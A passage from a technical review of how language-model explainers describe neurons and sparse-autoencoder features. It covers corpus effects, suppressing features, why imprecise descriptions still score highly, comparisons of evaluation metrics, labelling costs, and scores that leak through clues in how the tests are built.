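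Hard negatives probably matter more as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. Puri and colleagues generated text from each feature's description and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the feature's activations on that text stood out from those on random text. The average fell from 0.57 for a dictionary of about 16,000 features to 0.46 for one of about 65,000. They suggest that finer distinctions between features are harder for an explainer to put into words. Paulo and colleagues found slightly higher scores for a larger dictionary, but they tested descriptions on natural activating passages and random non-activating ones, and a description can pass that test without separating a feature from its close neighbors.

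### The choice of corpus

The dataset the examples come from also shapes the description. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that a direction's apparent meaning changed with the dataset. A single neuron can likewise seem to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow slice of English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar activations, so the sentences farthest along any direction are likely to be close together and share a theme. Another dataset has different sentences at the far end, so the theme changes. A description based on one dataset may therefore be too narrow, or it may name something that accompanies the real trigger only in that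 kind of text. Using several datasets remedies this.

Later results for SAE features confirm that the corpus matters, but not that the illusion is equally strong. Paulo and colleagues counted how often features in a dictionary of 131,000 fired on ten million tokens of RedPajama, a large web collection. On average, 30% fired fewer than 200 times, and 15% never fired, so an explainer that relies on RedPajama has no examples of those 15%. On the Pile, another large collection and a closer match to the dictionary's training data, the figures were 15% and 1%. A smaller dictionary of 16,000 features was less sensitive to the corpus, and only around 10% of its features fired fewer than 200 times on RedPajama.

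For features that did fire, the choice of corpus made little difference to the scores. The median detection score was 0.74 with RedPajama and 0.76 with the Pile. This is somewhat reassuring, and both corpora are far more varied than a typical dataset from 2021. But the explainer can write a different description of the same feature from each corpus, and the two can score equally well, each on its own text. A stricter test would score the description written from one corpus on text from the other.

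In image models, the corpus can even limit the words available to the explainer. Some methods match a neuron to objects that people have marked in a set of pictures. If nobody has marked snouts, no description can mention them, and the method may describe a neuron that responds to snouts as "dog". La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user supply any list of concepts and have a second model mark them. The resulting descriptions overlapped with the neurons' activity about as much as those from human annotations. The user still has to think of "snout" and choose pictures that contain snouts.

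### What the explainer tends to notice

Sometimes the evidence contains the answer and the explainer misses it. Explainers often describe a topic or a meaning when the unit responds to a particular word. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports that Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although its most active token is always "forever". Another description mentions energetic social activities, although the token is always "lively". The paper's own method wrote "forever" for the first feature but "lively atmosphere" for the second, which is still too narrow because the word also appeared in connection with debates and music. In *SAEExplainer*, a feature that responds to "Hates" in film titles has a label about third-person singular verbs.

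These are selected cases, so they can't show how common such failures are. Kim and colleagues tried to count them among 16,384 features. Three experts each spent about two hours sorting features, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. The categories included descriptions that miss a surface pattern, such as a shared word fragment, and descriptions that miss a shared context, such as a topic or tone.

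| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed surface pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| No coherent pattern in the activations | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

The two kinds of missed pattern together make up 5% to 9% of the features. The experts disagreed widely about the split, and the classifier's labels were poor, so the individual counts deserve little weight. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE, because so many features showed no coherent pattern. That may be right, but "no coherent pattern" means only that a person didn't find one in 20 examples. One expert said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than meanings. Another rejected the description "missing" for a feature, but accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". Some of the features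 that seem incoherent may therefore have patterns that both people and explainers miss.

Explainers are especially likely to miss patterns of letters. A language model receives text as tokens, so it has no direct access to the letters in a word and must rely on what it has learned about spelling. If a unit fires on words containing "buff", the explainer can compare the words' meanings more easily than their letters. It then produces a description at the wrong level of abstraction, or one that lists several unrelated meanings.

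A better prompt may help. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a study of small trained additions to a language model, uses a prompt that tells the explainer to note when a unit always fires on the same token and whether the context matters. One of the paper's selected descriptions names both the word, "closed", and its setting, mathematical topology. Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not help in Paulo and colleagues' tests. Changing the evidence is a more direct remedy. Adding a few passages that contain "eternal" and "everlasting" but do not activate the "forever" feature would make it hard to describe that feature by its meaning.

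### Context outside the passage

The passage shown to the explainer may be too short to include the condition that matters. Paulo and colleagues use 32-token passages in which the active token can be anywhere. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activation on a token can depend only on that token and the text before it. If the active token is third, the passage contains two tokens of relevant context and 29 that had no effect on the activation. Any pattern in those 29 is at most something that tends to accompany the trigger. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by showing the active token and up to 32 tokens before it.

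Suppose a unit fires on "shall" only in documents that began as contracts. An explainer given a short passage may see only the word and a few neighbors, and write "the word 'shall'", which is too broad. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to describe such long-range features poorly, and leave them for later work. Some such features seem to exist in their data, since 15% of features never fired when the model read text in pieces of 256 tokens, but only 5% never fired with pieces of 1,024.

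Changing the length of the examples made no significant difference to the explanations' scores. This doesn't show that short examples are enough, because a scorer that reads equally short passages lacks the same context as the explainer. Longer passages take more compute and leave room for fewer examples in a prompt. A check that takes less compute is to cut the earlier text from an activating passage and run the model again. If the activation disappears, the explainer needs to see the earlier text.

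Researchers also remove some evidence on purpose. Many models place a special token at the beginning of each text, and Paulo and colleagues discard activations on it for Gemma because the SAEs were not trained on them. Ronge and colleagues ask more broadly whether a feature could behave abnormally without the automatic description showing it. A description written without the special token may be right about ordinary words, but it shouldn't be presented as covering every input.

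### Units that respond to an absence

Activating examples are least informative when a unit depends on something being absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define this with an intervention. Take an input $x$ and let $C$ be 1 if a certain concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The unit $f$ encodes the absence of the concept in that input if adding the concept lowers the activation:

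$$f([x,\,C=1])<f([x,\,C=0])$$

A network can easily build a unit that computes "A and not B" by giving it a positive connection from a detector for A and a negative connection from a detector for B. For example, a unit that helps to identify Irish setters might respond to features of a setter and be suppressed by the snout of another breed. The pictures that activate it most strongly would all show setters without the other snout. The explainer cannot identify the missing snout as relevant from these pictures, because countless other things are missing too.

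Hesse and colleagues tested how common such suppression is in image classifiers. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The patch was either random or came from the images that activated the unit least.

| Average activation | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 |
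| Patch from the least activating images | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The random patch shows how much of the drop comes just from covering a corner of the image. The suppressing patch cut the activation far more, by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50. In the examples the researchers examined, the unit often responded to one class and was suppressed by a similar one, such as Border collies and Leonbergers.

Here the near miss is too broad, because the description "Border collie" also covers pictures of a Border collie beside a Leonberger. Some explanation methods for images allow "and not" in a description. They choose the excluded concept because it rarely overlaps with the unit's activity in the dataset, but rare overlap doesn't show that the concept suppresses the unit. When Hesse and colleagues pasted concepts chosen this way into images, the unit's activation fell no more than it did with random patches.

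Overlooking an absence can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier of skin lesions on images in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a colorful patch beside it. A standard correction discouraged the model from treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. When the researchers put patches on the malignant images instead of the benign ones, the model identified only 17% of them as malignant, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Correcting for the absence as well raised this to 43%.

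The remedy is to examine the inputs that give the feature its lowest values. For an SAE feature, this means reading $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_i$ before the ReLU sets negative values to zero, because afterwards a strongly suppressed feature looks the same as one with nothing to respond to. The lowest values over a whole corpus may come from irrelevant text, so it is better to search passages that fit the description but don't activate the feature. A researcher can then add the suspected suppressor to an activating passage and see whether the activation falls. Hesse and colleagues worked only with images and leave language models to future research, so it is still unclear how many text features have descriptions that omit a suppressor.

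## Why a near miss can get a high score

The usual tests use passages on which the unit fires, plus only a few random ones. The rarer the feature, the less likely such a test is to include the passages that a near miss gets wrong.

### A description that covers twice too much

In 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, gave the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Researchers have known about this problem since the method was introduced. OpenAI's paper credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

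Suppose that the feature fires on 1,000 passages in a collection of one million. The description "the word 'stop'" covers all of these and 1,000 others, such as passages about a bus stop. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Feature fires | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "stop" | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Doesn't contain "stop" | 0 | 998,000 |

Recall is perfect, but precision is only 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. If 1 stands for firing or covered and 0 for the opposite, the correlation over the whole collection is

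$$r=\frac{1{,}000\times 998{,}000-1{,}000\times 0}{\sqrt{2{,}000\times 998{,}000\times 1{,}000\times 999{,}000}}\approx 0.71$$

Now give a scorer 50 passages on which the feature fires and 50 random silent ones, and assume that it applies the description without error. It accepts all 50 firing passages. Each silent passage has only about a 0.1% chance of containing "stop", so 95% of such tests include no mistake at all and give a balanced accuracy of exactly 1. Other measures are no better on the same 100 passages:

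| Measure | All 1,000,000 passages | 50 firing and 50 silent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.9990 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.9995 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.9990 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |

Bayes' rule explains the difference between the columns. Let π be the share of passages on which the feature fires, R the recall, and f the share of silent passages that the description wrongly covers. Then

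$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)f}$$

In the whole collection, π and f are both about 0.001, so correct and mistaken matches are about equally common. The test raises π to 0.5 but leaves f unchanged, which makes mistaken matches about a thousand times rarer relative to correct ones.

Adding random passages is unlikely to expose the error unless there are thousands of them. Five would expose it about 0.5% of the time. EleutherAI's detection test used 50 firing passages and 20 random silent ones, which would expose it about 2% of the time. A 95% chance of finding even one mistake requires about 3,000 random passages, and one mistake among 3,000 silent passages would still leave balanced accuracy at 0.9998. A real scorer's own errors would easily hide a difference that small. EleutherAI acknowledges that its scores favor recall.

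### Top-and-random sampling

Top-and-random sampling usually combines five top excerpts with five random ones, which ensures that the feature fires somewhere in the test. If all ten passages were drawn at random from the collection above, 99% of the time the feature would fire on none of them, and the correlation would be undefined.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* shows what this costs. Take the neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Let p be the share of excerpts in the corpus that contain "2001". The chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is

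$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

If p is 0.1%, the random excerpts contradict the description in about 0.5% of tests, as before. In the other 99.5%, the description can get a perfect score although it is wrong about one of its two years.

The derivation leaves out the five top excerpts. These might also mention 2001, since neighboring years often appear together, and such an excerpt could reveal the mistake because simulation scores every token. But a passage with "don't stop" is less likely to also mention a bus stop. EleutherAI argues that even then, a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still reach a high correlation.

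When OpenAI released the method, it warned that even a high-scoring explanation may do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the explanation only describes a correlation.

### A description that misses only weak activations

The narrow description, "'stop' after 'don't'", can also get a perfect top-and-random score. Suppose the feature reaches 8 on 500 passages with "don't stop" and only 1 on 500 passages with "won't stop". The five top excerpts will all contain "don't stop", and the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains "won't stop" is about 0.25%.

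In this case, measuring the correlation over the whole collection makes matters worse:

| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The true description gets the lower correlation. For a feature that fires rarely, the correlation with a description that covers N passages is approximately

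$$r\approx\frac{\sum_{\text{covered}}a_i}{\sqrt{N\sum_{\text{all}}a_i^2}}$$

Squaring the activations gives the weak ones little weight, so the "won't stop" passages contribute only 500 to a total of 32,500. Omitting them from the description therefore barely lowers the correlation. Including them lowers it more, because the description then makes the same prediction for an activation of 1 as for an activation of 8. With equal numbers of strong and weak passages, the true description gets the higher correlation only if the weak activations are at least 41% as large as the strong ones. A scorer that could predict the strength of each activation would avoid the problem, but ordinary descriptions seldom mention strength.

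A detection test is much better at catching this near miss if its firing passages come from the whole range of activations. Half of them would contain "won't stop", the scorer would reject these, and balanced accuracy would fall to 0.75. So the same test can detect that a description is too narrow and still give a nearly perfect score to one that is too broad.

Ignoring some weak activations may be harmless. EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to be less related to a feature's main meaning and harder to score. But in Oikarinen and Weng's image classifier, most of a neuron's impact came from outside its strongest activations, so we can't assume the rest are safe to ignore.

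### High-scoring descriptions under a stricter test

These calculations show that a description can get a high score despite a large error. To find out how often this happens, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers drew them at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

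The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fit the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 was unreliable on descriptions about spelling, so they used a simple program for those cases.

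Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons did not fire on about a third of the phrases that their descriptions covered. Average recall was 0.50, so the descriptions missed half of the text on which the neurons fired. The average F1 was 0.56. One neuron labeled "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on "1959" but not on "2003", and it also fired in a sentence about revamping a website. The descriptions did contain real information, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of zero.

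F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. All 300 descriptions had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a range this narrow weakens any correlation. The result therefore doesn't show that the original score is useless for telling poor descriptions from good ones, but it does show that a higher score within this range was no reason to trust a description more.

The new test was stricter than the old one in two ways. It gave every listed phrase equal weight, so "2001" counted as much as "2000" regardless of how often each appears in ordinary text. It also counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas faint activations hardly affect a simulation score. Counting faint activations may explain some of the low recall, but it can't explain the low precision because it can only raise precision.

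The researchers also tested whether the descriptions fit groups of neurons better than single neurons. They trained a small classifier on the activations of several neurons with similar descriptions and used it to predict whether text fit the description. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. But 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so most of the improvement came from using more neurons. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the neurons' activations and found even less support for the descriptions.

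### Which metrics register the error

If a description becomes clearly worse, its score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether this holds for 18 metrics. They treat every evaluation as a comparison of two lists, one of the unit's activations on each input and one of labels that record whether each input fits the description. They then damage the labels and measure how the score changes.

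The missing-labels test scores the best available description of a unit, then changes each positive label to zero with a probability of one half and computes the score again. This imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test keeps the positive labels and adds about as many new ones to random other inputs, which imitates a description that is too broad. Applying the extra-labels test to a perfect description of the "stop" feature gives 1,000 correct labels and 1,000 extra ones, the same numbers as for the description "the word 'stop'".

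They rescaled the metrics to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often a score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passes if this happens more than 90% of the time in every test. The real units came from eight settings covering both image and language models. The simulated units matched their descriptions perfectly and fired on anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000.

| Metric | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, simulated |
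|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 100% | 54% | 60% |
| AUC | 95% | 100% | 59% | 60% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 100% | 60% | 44% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) passed. Recall never fell in the extra-labels test, because adding labels can't make a description miss anything it covered before. Many studies with human raters in effect measure recall, because the raters see only a unit's top inputs and judge whether they fit a description. Plain accuracy failed both tests because it depends mostly on the many inputs that neither activate the unit nor fit the description.

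The same correlation formula passes on all inputs and fails with top-and-random sampling, so the choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of metric. The failures also depend on how often the unit fires. The next table shows how far the scores of the simulated units fell in the extra-labels test:

| Share of inputs on which the unit fires | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
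| Balanced accuracy | 0.498 | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.493 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 0.478 | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.146 |
| F1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.333 |

For a unit that fires on a share γ of inputs, balanced accuracy falls by γ/(2(1−γ)), because the extra labels go to a share γ/(1−γ) of the silent inputs, which make up half of the score. The "stop" feature, with γ = 0.001, belongs in the 0.1% column. Its correlation falls from 1 to 0.71, and rescaling halves the difference to 0.147. Balanced accuracy works well for a unit that fires half of the time, but SAE features fire far less often. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the average feature fires on fewer than one token in 100,000.

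Passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good metric. The tests also damage labels at random, whereas the mistakes of a near miss have something in common. To check whether this matters, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image classifier with real categories, replacing a class with a broader or narrower one from a standard hierarchy of words. The same five metrics passed. Oikarinen and colleagues call the results essentially identical, but the figures for balanced accuracy differed. Its score fell for 65% of the units when the broader category was real, which is still well short of passing, and for none when the labels were random. The difference may arise because real categories add more inputs than the random test does.

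Neither version tests a description that misses only weak activations, because removing labels at random removes both strong and weak cases. Correlation can therefore pass both tests and still give "'stop' after 'don't'" a higher score than the true description. F1 avoids that mistake only if weak activations count as firing. Researchers often set the threshold higher, for example at the top few percent of activations, and weaker activations then count as not firing.

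### Neurons whose concept is known

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on neurons whose correct descriptions are known. The last layer of an image classifier, for example, has one neuron for each class, so the correct description of the "lizard" neuron is "lizard". They scored every neuron against every description in a list and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means every correct pair scored higher than every incorrect pair, and guessing gives about 0.

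| Metric | Average result | Average rank out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 0.88 | 1.6 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 2.3 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 3.9 |
| F1 or IoU | 0.81 | 6.7 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 7.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 7.3 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 11.0 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 11.3 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 | 10.7 |

F1 and IoU share a row because they always put descriptions in the same order. Cosine similarity ranks high, but its result fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when the researchers added 1 to every activation of the neurons in a bird classifier, while the other metrics didn't change. A constant shift doesn't change what a neuron responds to, so correlation, which subtracts the average first, is the safer choice.

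Balanced accuracy scores nearly the same as F1 here, even though it failed the extra-labels test. Most of the wrong descriptions in the list are far from the truth, and rejecting "teapot" for a lizard neuron is much easier than rejecting "reptile". The ranking is therefore better evidence of how well a metric finds roughly the right description than of how well it catches near misses. Oikarinen and colleagues add that last-layer neurons may differ systematically from the hidden units that researchers usually want to explain.

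### What it costs to find the errors

These results suggest using a metric such as F1 or correlation on inputs that represent the whole collection. Computing the activations is easy, since one run of the model gives them all, but deciding which inputs fit the description takes more work. Recall is easy to estimate because the tester already knows where the unit fires and needs labels only for those inputs. To estimate precision, the tester has to find inputs that fit the description, and these may be very rare. In the one-million-passage example, a random sample would need 50,000 passages to include 100 with the word "stop", whereas a typical test uses only 100 passages in total.

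*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that having three people label 50,000 images for a single description would cost about $600, and that evaluating a few thousand neurons could cost around a million dollars. Smaller random samples are risky because they often contain no image that fits the description, according to an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

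Importance sampling reduces the number of labels. The tester draws informative inputs more often than others and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of drawing input x in a uniform sample and q(x) is the probability actually used, weighting each result by p(x)/q(x) gives the same average as uniform sampling would:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[h(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

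For correlation, h(x) is the product of the activation and the label, after subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to the size of this product. The labels aren't known in advance, so the researchers predicted them with SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They drew 80% of the inputs according to these predictions and 20% uniformly, so every image had some chance of being selected.

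A second problem is that the raters were wrong about 23% of the time. When a concept is rare, mistaken "yes" answers can greatly outnumber correct ones. The study used Bayes' rule to compute the probability that a concept is present, rather than a majority vote, which would treat the concept as certainly present whenever at least two of the three raters said yes. If 5% of images contain the concept, the probability is only about 66% when all three raters say yes, and 15% when two do.

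Importance sampling cut the number of inputs needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13, and the Bayesian method cut the number of ratings per input by a factor of about three. Together they reduced the cost of evaluating 1,000 descriptions from about $90,000 to $2,160. Each description needed 180 images and three raters. The best explanation method had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Newer methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this partly to the newer methods' reliance on top activations, but the raters weren't experts and may have favored simple descriptions.

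The savings depend on how well the guessing model recognizes the concept. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, the average error in the estimated correlation fell from 68% of the true value to 9% for the half of the neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognized almost perfectly. Where SigLIP was close to chance, the error was still 27%. These figures come from a simulation in which raters made no mistakes. With real raters, the average error under the study's settings is 20% to 25%. This is accurate enough to compare methods over many neurons, but not to judge a single description with confidence. Doubling what a perfect description covers lowers its correlation by 29%, barely more than the error.

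The study tested only image-model neurons, which tend to be at least slightly active on many images. Its sampling rule wouldn't work for the "stop" feature. When the feature is silent, its activation is very close to its average of almost zero, so the product in the formula is tiny even for a passage that contains "stop". Even with perfect guesses, the rule would select a firing passage about 800 times as often as a silent passage with "stop". A sample of 180 passages would include a silent passage with "stop" only about one time in six. Without one, the estimated correlation would be close to 1.

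A better rule for rare features is to choose passages that fit the description, whether or not the feature fires. The tester could draw 100 passages from the 2,000 that contain "stop" and another 100 from the whole collection. The feature would not fire on about half of the first 100, so precision would be 0.5, give or take 0.05. For measures that depend on the whole collection, the tester gives each passage with "stop" a weight of about 0.004 and every other passage a weight of 2. The 50 passages where the feature does not fire then represent 50 × 0.004/200, or 0.1% of the collection, which is the correct share. This works only if the tester can find the passages that fit. A text search is enough for "stop", but for a description such as "deception" a model has to find them, and errors in the passages it overlooks will be as hard to find as before.

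## Scores that depend on how the test was built

A description can also score well for reasons unrelated to what it says. The software that builds a test chooses passages, crops them, marks some of their tokens and puts them in order, and these choices can leave clues to the right answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tried to pass the usual tests with simple rules that used only these clues, not the description or the words of the passages.

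### Passing a fuzzing test by counting marks

Neuronpedia stores the results of many fuzzing tests, including each verdict from the language models used as scorers. A typical test has 20 passages on which the feature fires and five on which it does not, all with some tokens marked for the scorer to judge.

The software marks the two kinds of passage differently. In a firing passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest. A silent passage has no activations, so the software marks a fixed number of tokens in arbitrary positions. That number is the average count of tokens per firing passage on which the feature fires at all, rounded up. The average includes many tokens below the 30% threshold, so silent passages usually get more marks than firing ones.

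Suppose each firing passage has activations of 10, 2, 1 and 0.5 on four tokens and zero elsewhere. Only the 10 reaches the threshold of 3, so each firing passage gets one mark, while each silent passage gets four. Anyone who knows that *n* is 4 can get every answer right by saying "no" to passages with four marks and "yes" to the others.

Chen applied this rule to 1,001 stored tests of 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Passages where the feature didn't fire had 3.6 marks on average, and passages where it fired had 1.9. The counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers on the same tests. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them, but a published version of the scoring software produced the same marks on every passage.

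The comparison is a little unfair to the scorers, because *n* comes from the activations and they never saw it. Another rule, which doesn't need *n*, is to answer "yes" whenever a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the test. This rule scored 0.905. Chen thought of it after seeing the data, but committed to it before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the scorers scored 0.844. On 27 tests of features from Gemma 2 2B, the result was too uncertain to say which did better.

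The current version of Delphi, EleutherAI's software for these tests, leaves a different clue. It always marks the 25th token in a silent passage of 32 tokens, but that token is marked in only 4.3% of firing passages. Answering "yes" whenever the 25th token is unmarked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

### Clues in simulation tests

Neuronpedia crops its GPT-2 passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation. In 91.3% of the firing passages, the peak is therefore on the ninth token. A rule that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others has an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. If the feature fires only on middle tokens, the correlation is

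$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

where π is the share of tokens in the middle position, here 1/17, and κ is the standard deviation of the activations on middle tokens divided by their mean. With 20 equally strong peaks and five silent passages, κ² is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.89. Nothing in this calculation depends on what the feature responds to.

OpenAI's tests for GPT-2 XL mix a neuron's top excerpts with random ones, which provides another kind of clue. Chen took 400 of these neurons and predicted each token's activation as the average for its excerpt. This gave a correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations from real descriptions. The excerpt averages come from the true activations, which were not available to GPT-4. But a cruder rule that predicts 1 throughout the five top excerpts and 0 elsewhere still reached 0.227.

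A description can earn this kind of credit honestly by naming the subject of the top excerpts. It can do so without identifying the right tokens, however. For a feature that fires on "tight end", the label "American football" would tell the top excerpts from random ones but not the active words from their neighbors. Chen separates the two kinds of success with a formula:

$$r=\eta\hat\eta\cdot r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\cdot r_{\text{within}}$$

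Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the true and predicted excerpt averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation that remains after subtracting each excerpt's average from its tokens. The score would be $\eta$ if every token were predicted to have its excerpt's true average, and $\hat\eta$ is the same quantity for the predictions. The "American football" label would have a high $r_{\text{between}}$ and a low $r_{\text{within}}$, so reporting $r_{\text{within}}$ separately would help expose it.

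### Whether the scorers use the clues

A rule can exploit a clue that language models ignore, so Chen tested whether the scorers used the marks by giving each silent passage the pattern of marks from a firing passage. If the two kinds of passage have the same distribution of patterns, no rule based on marks alone can be expected to beat 0.5. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, which had produced about half of the stored results, changed by only 0.001, so it had evidently not been counting marks.

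Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main scorer, also showed no sign of counting, but it may have relied partly on position. It accepted firing passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token had no mark. Such passages may be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate for the same passages fell by less than four points, which could be chance.

These results cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on comparisons between features. A balanced accuracy of 0.84 is hard to interpret as evidence for a description when a rule that ignores the description gets 0.97. But Chen did not find that the clues had changed which features' descriptions scored higher than others. Across 49 features, scores on Neuronpedia's cropped passages and on newly built passages had a rank correlation of 0.73. However, the test for reordering may have been too weak to detect a problem. When Chen planted a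 position clue in half of the features, scores rose but the ranking hardly moved, so nobody knows how large a reordering the test would have detected.

### Beating the best rule that ignores the description

Chen proposes that researchers treat a score as evidence about a description only if it passes two checks. Let $\text{score}(f;e)$ be the score of scorer *f* with description *e*, let $\tilde e$ be a description taken from another feature, and let $S_G$ be the best score that any rule in a chosen set *G* achieves without reading the description. The conditions are

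$$\text{score}(f;e)>S_G\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{score}(f;\tilde e)\le S_G$$

The second condition is the shuffled-explanation control, which gives the scorer another feature's description. If the scorer does equally well with that description, its score can't be due to the correct one. The stored fuzzing results already fail the first condition, since 0.838 is below 0.969.

To show that a scorer can meet this standard, Chen built new tests from ordinary web text. Each of the 49 features had about five 64-token passages with the peak in a random position and five passages chosen at random. The middle-token rule scored 0.003 on these tests. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, had an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, also depended on the description,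 scoring 0.194 with the real ones and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

Jev's score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's crops to 0.331. A further experiment suggests that the length of the passages contributed to the drop, rather than the loss of the position clue. Cutting the same passages to 17 tokens instead of 64 raised the score by 0.084, whereas centering them on the peak lowered it by 0.006. Passage length therefore affected the score, even though it has no bearing on whether a description is true.

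A nearly correct description can easily beat the shuffled control, because a shuffled description usually concerns an unrelated subject. For example, "the word 'stop'" would beat it even for a feature that fires only on "don't stop" and "won't stop". Using a close rival as the control would make the test much more demanding, and Chen's data suggest that small tests can't reliably make that comparison. Most of the 49 features had two stored descriptions, and some had more. When Chen split the passages of one set in half, the best-scoring description differed between the halves for 25% to 31% of the features. Ten passages per feature were enough to distinguish the right description from a random one, but often not from another attempt at describing the same feature.

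### The same feature with a different score

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores depend on choices that researchers often treat as minor details. For one feature in Pythia-160M, a small open model, an explainer wrote nearly identical descriptions from five random selections of passages. The descriptions' simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

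The experiments used two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four metrics: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity, from Puri and colleagues, checks whether the passages with the strongest activations are the ones that express the described concept. Each experiment changed only one thing: the corpus, the random draw of ten passages from a feature's top 100, the explainer, the wording of the description or the design of the SAE.

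The intraclass correlation (ICC) summarizes how consistent the scores are:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. By convention, 0.75 is good and values below 0.5 are poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when a feature's scores differ from one another as much as they differ from other features' scores.

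| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
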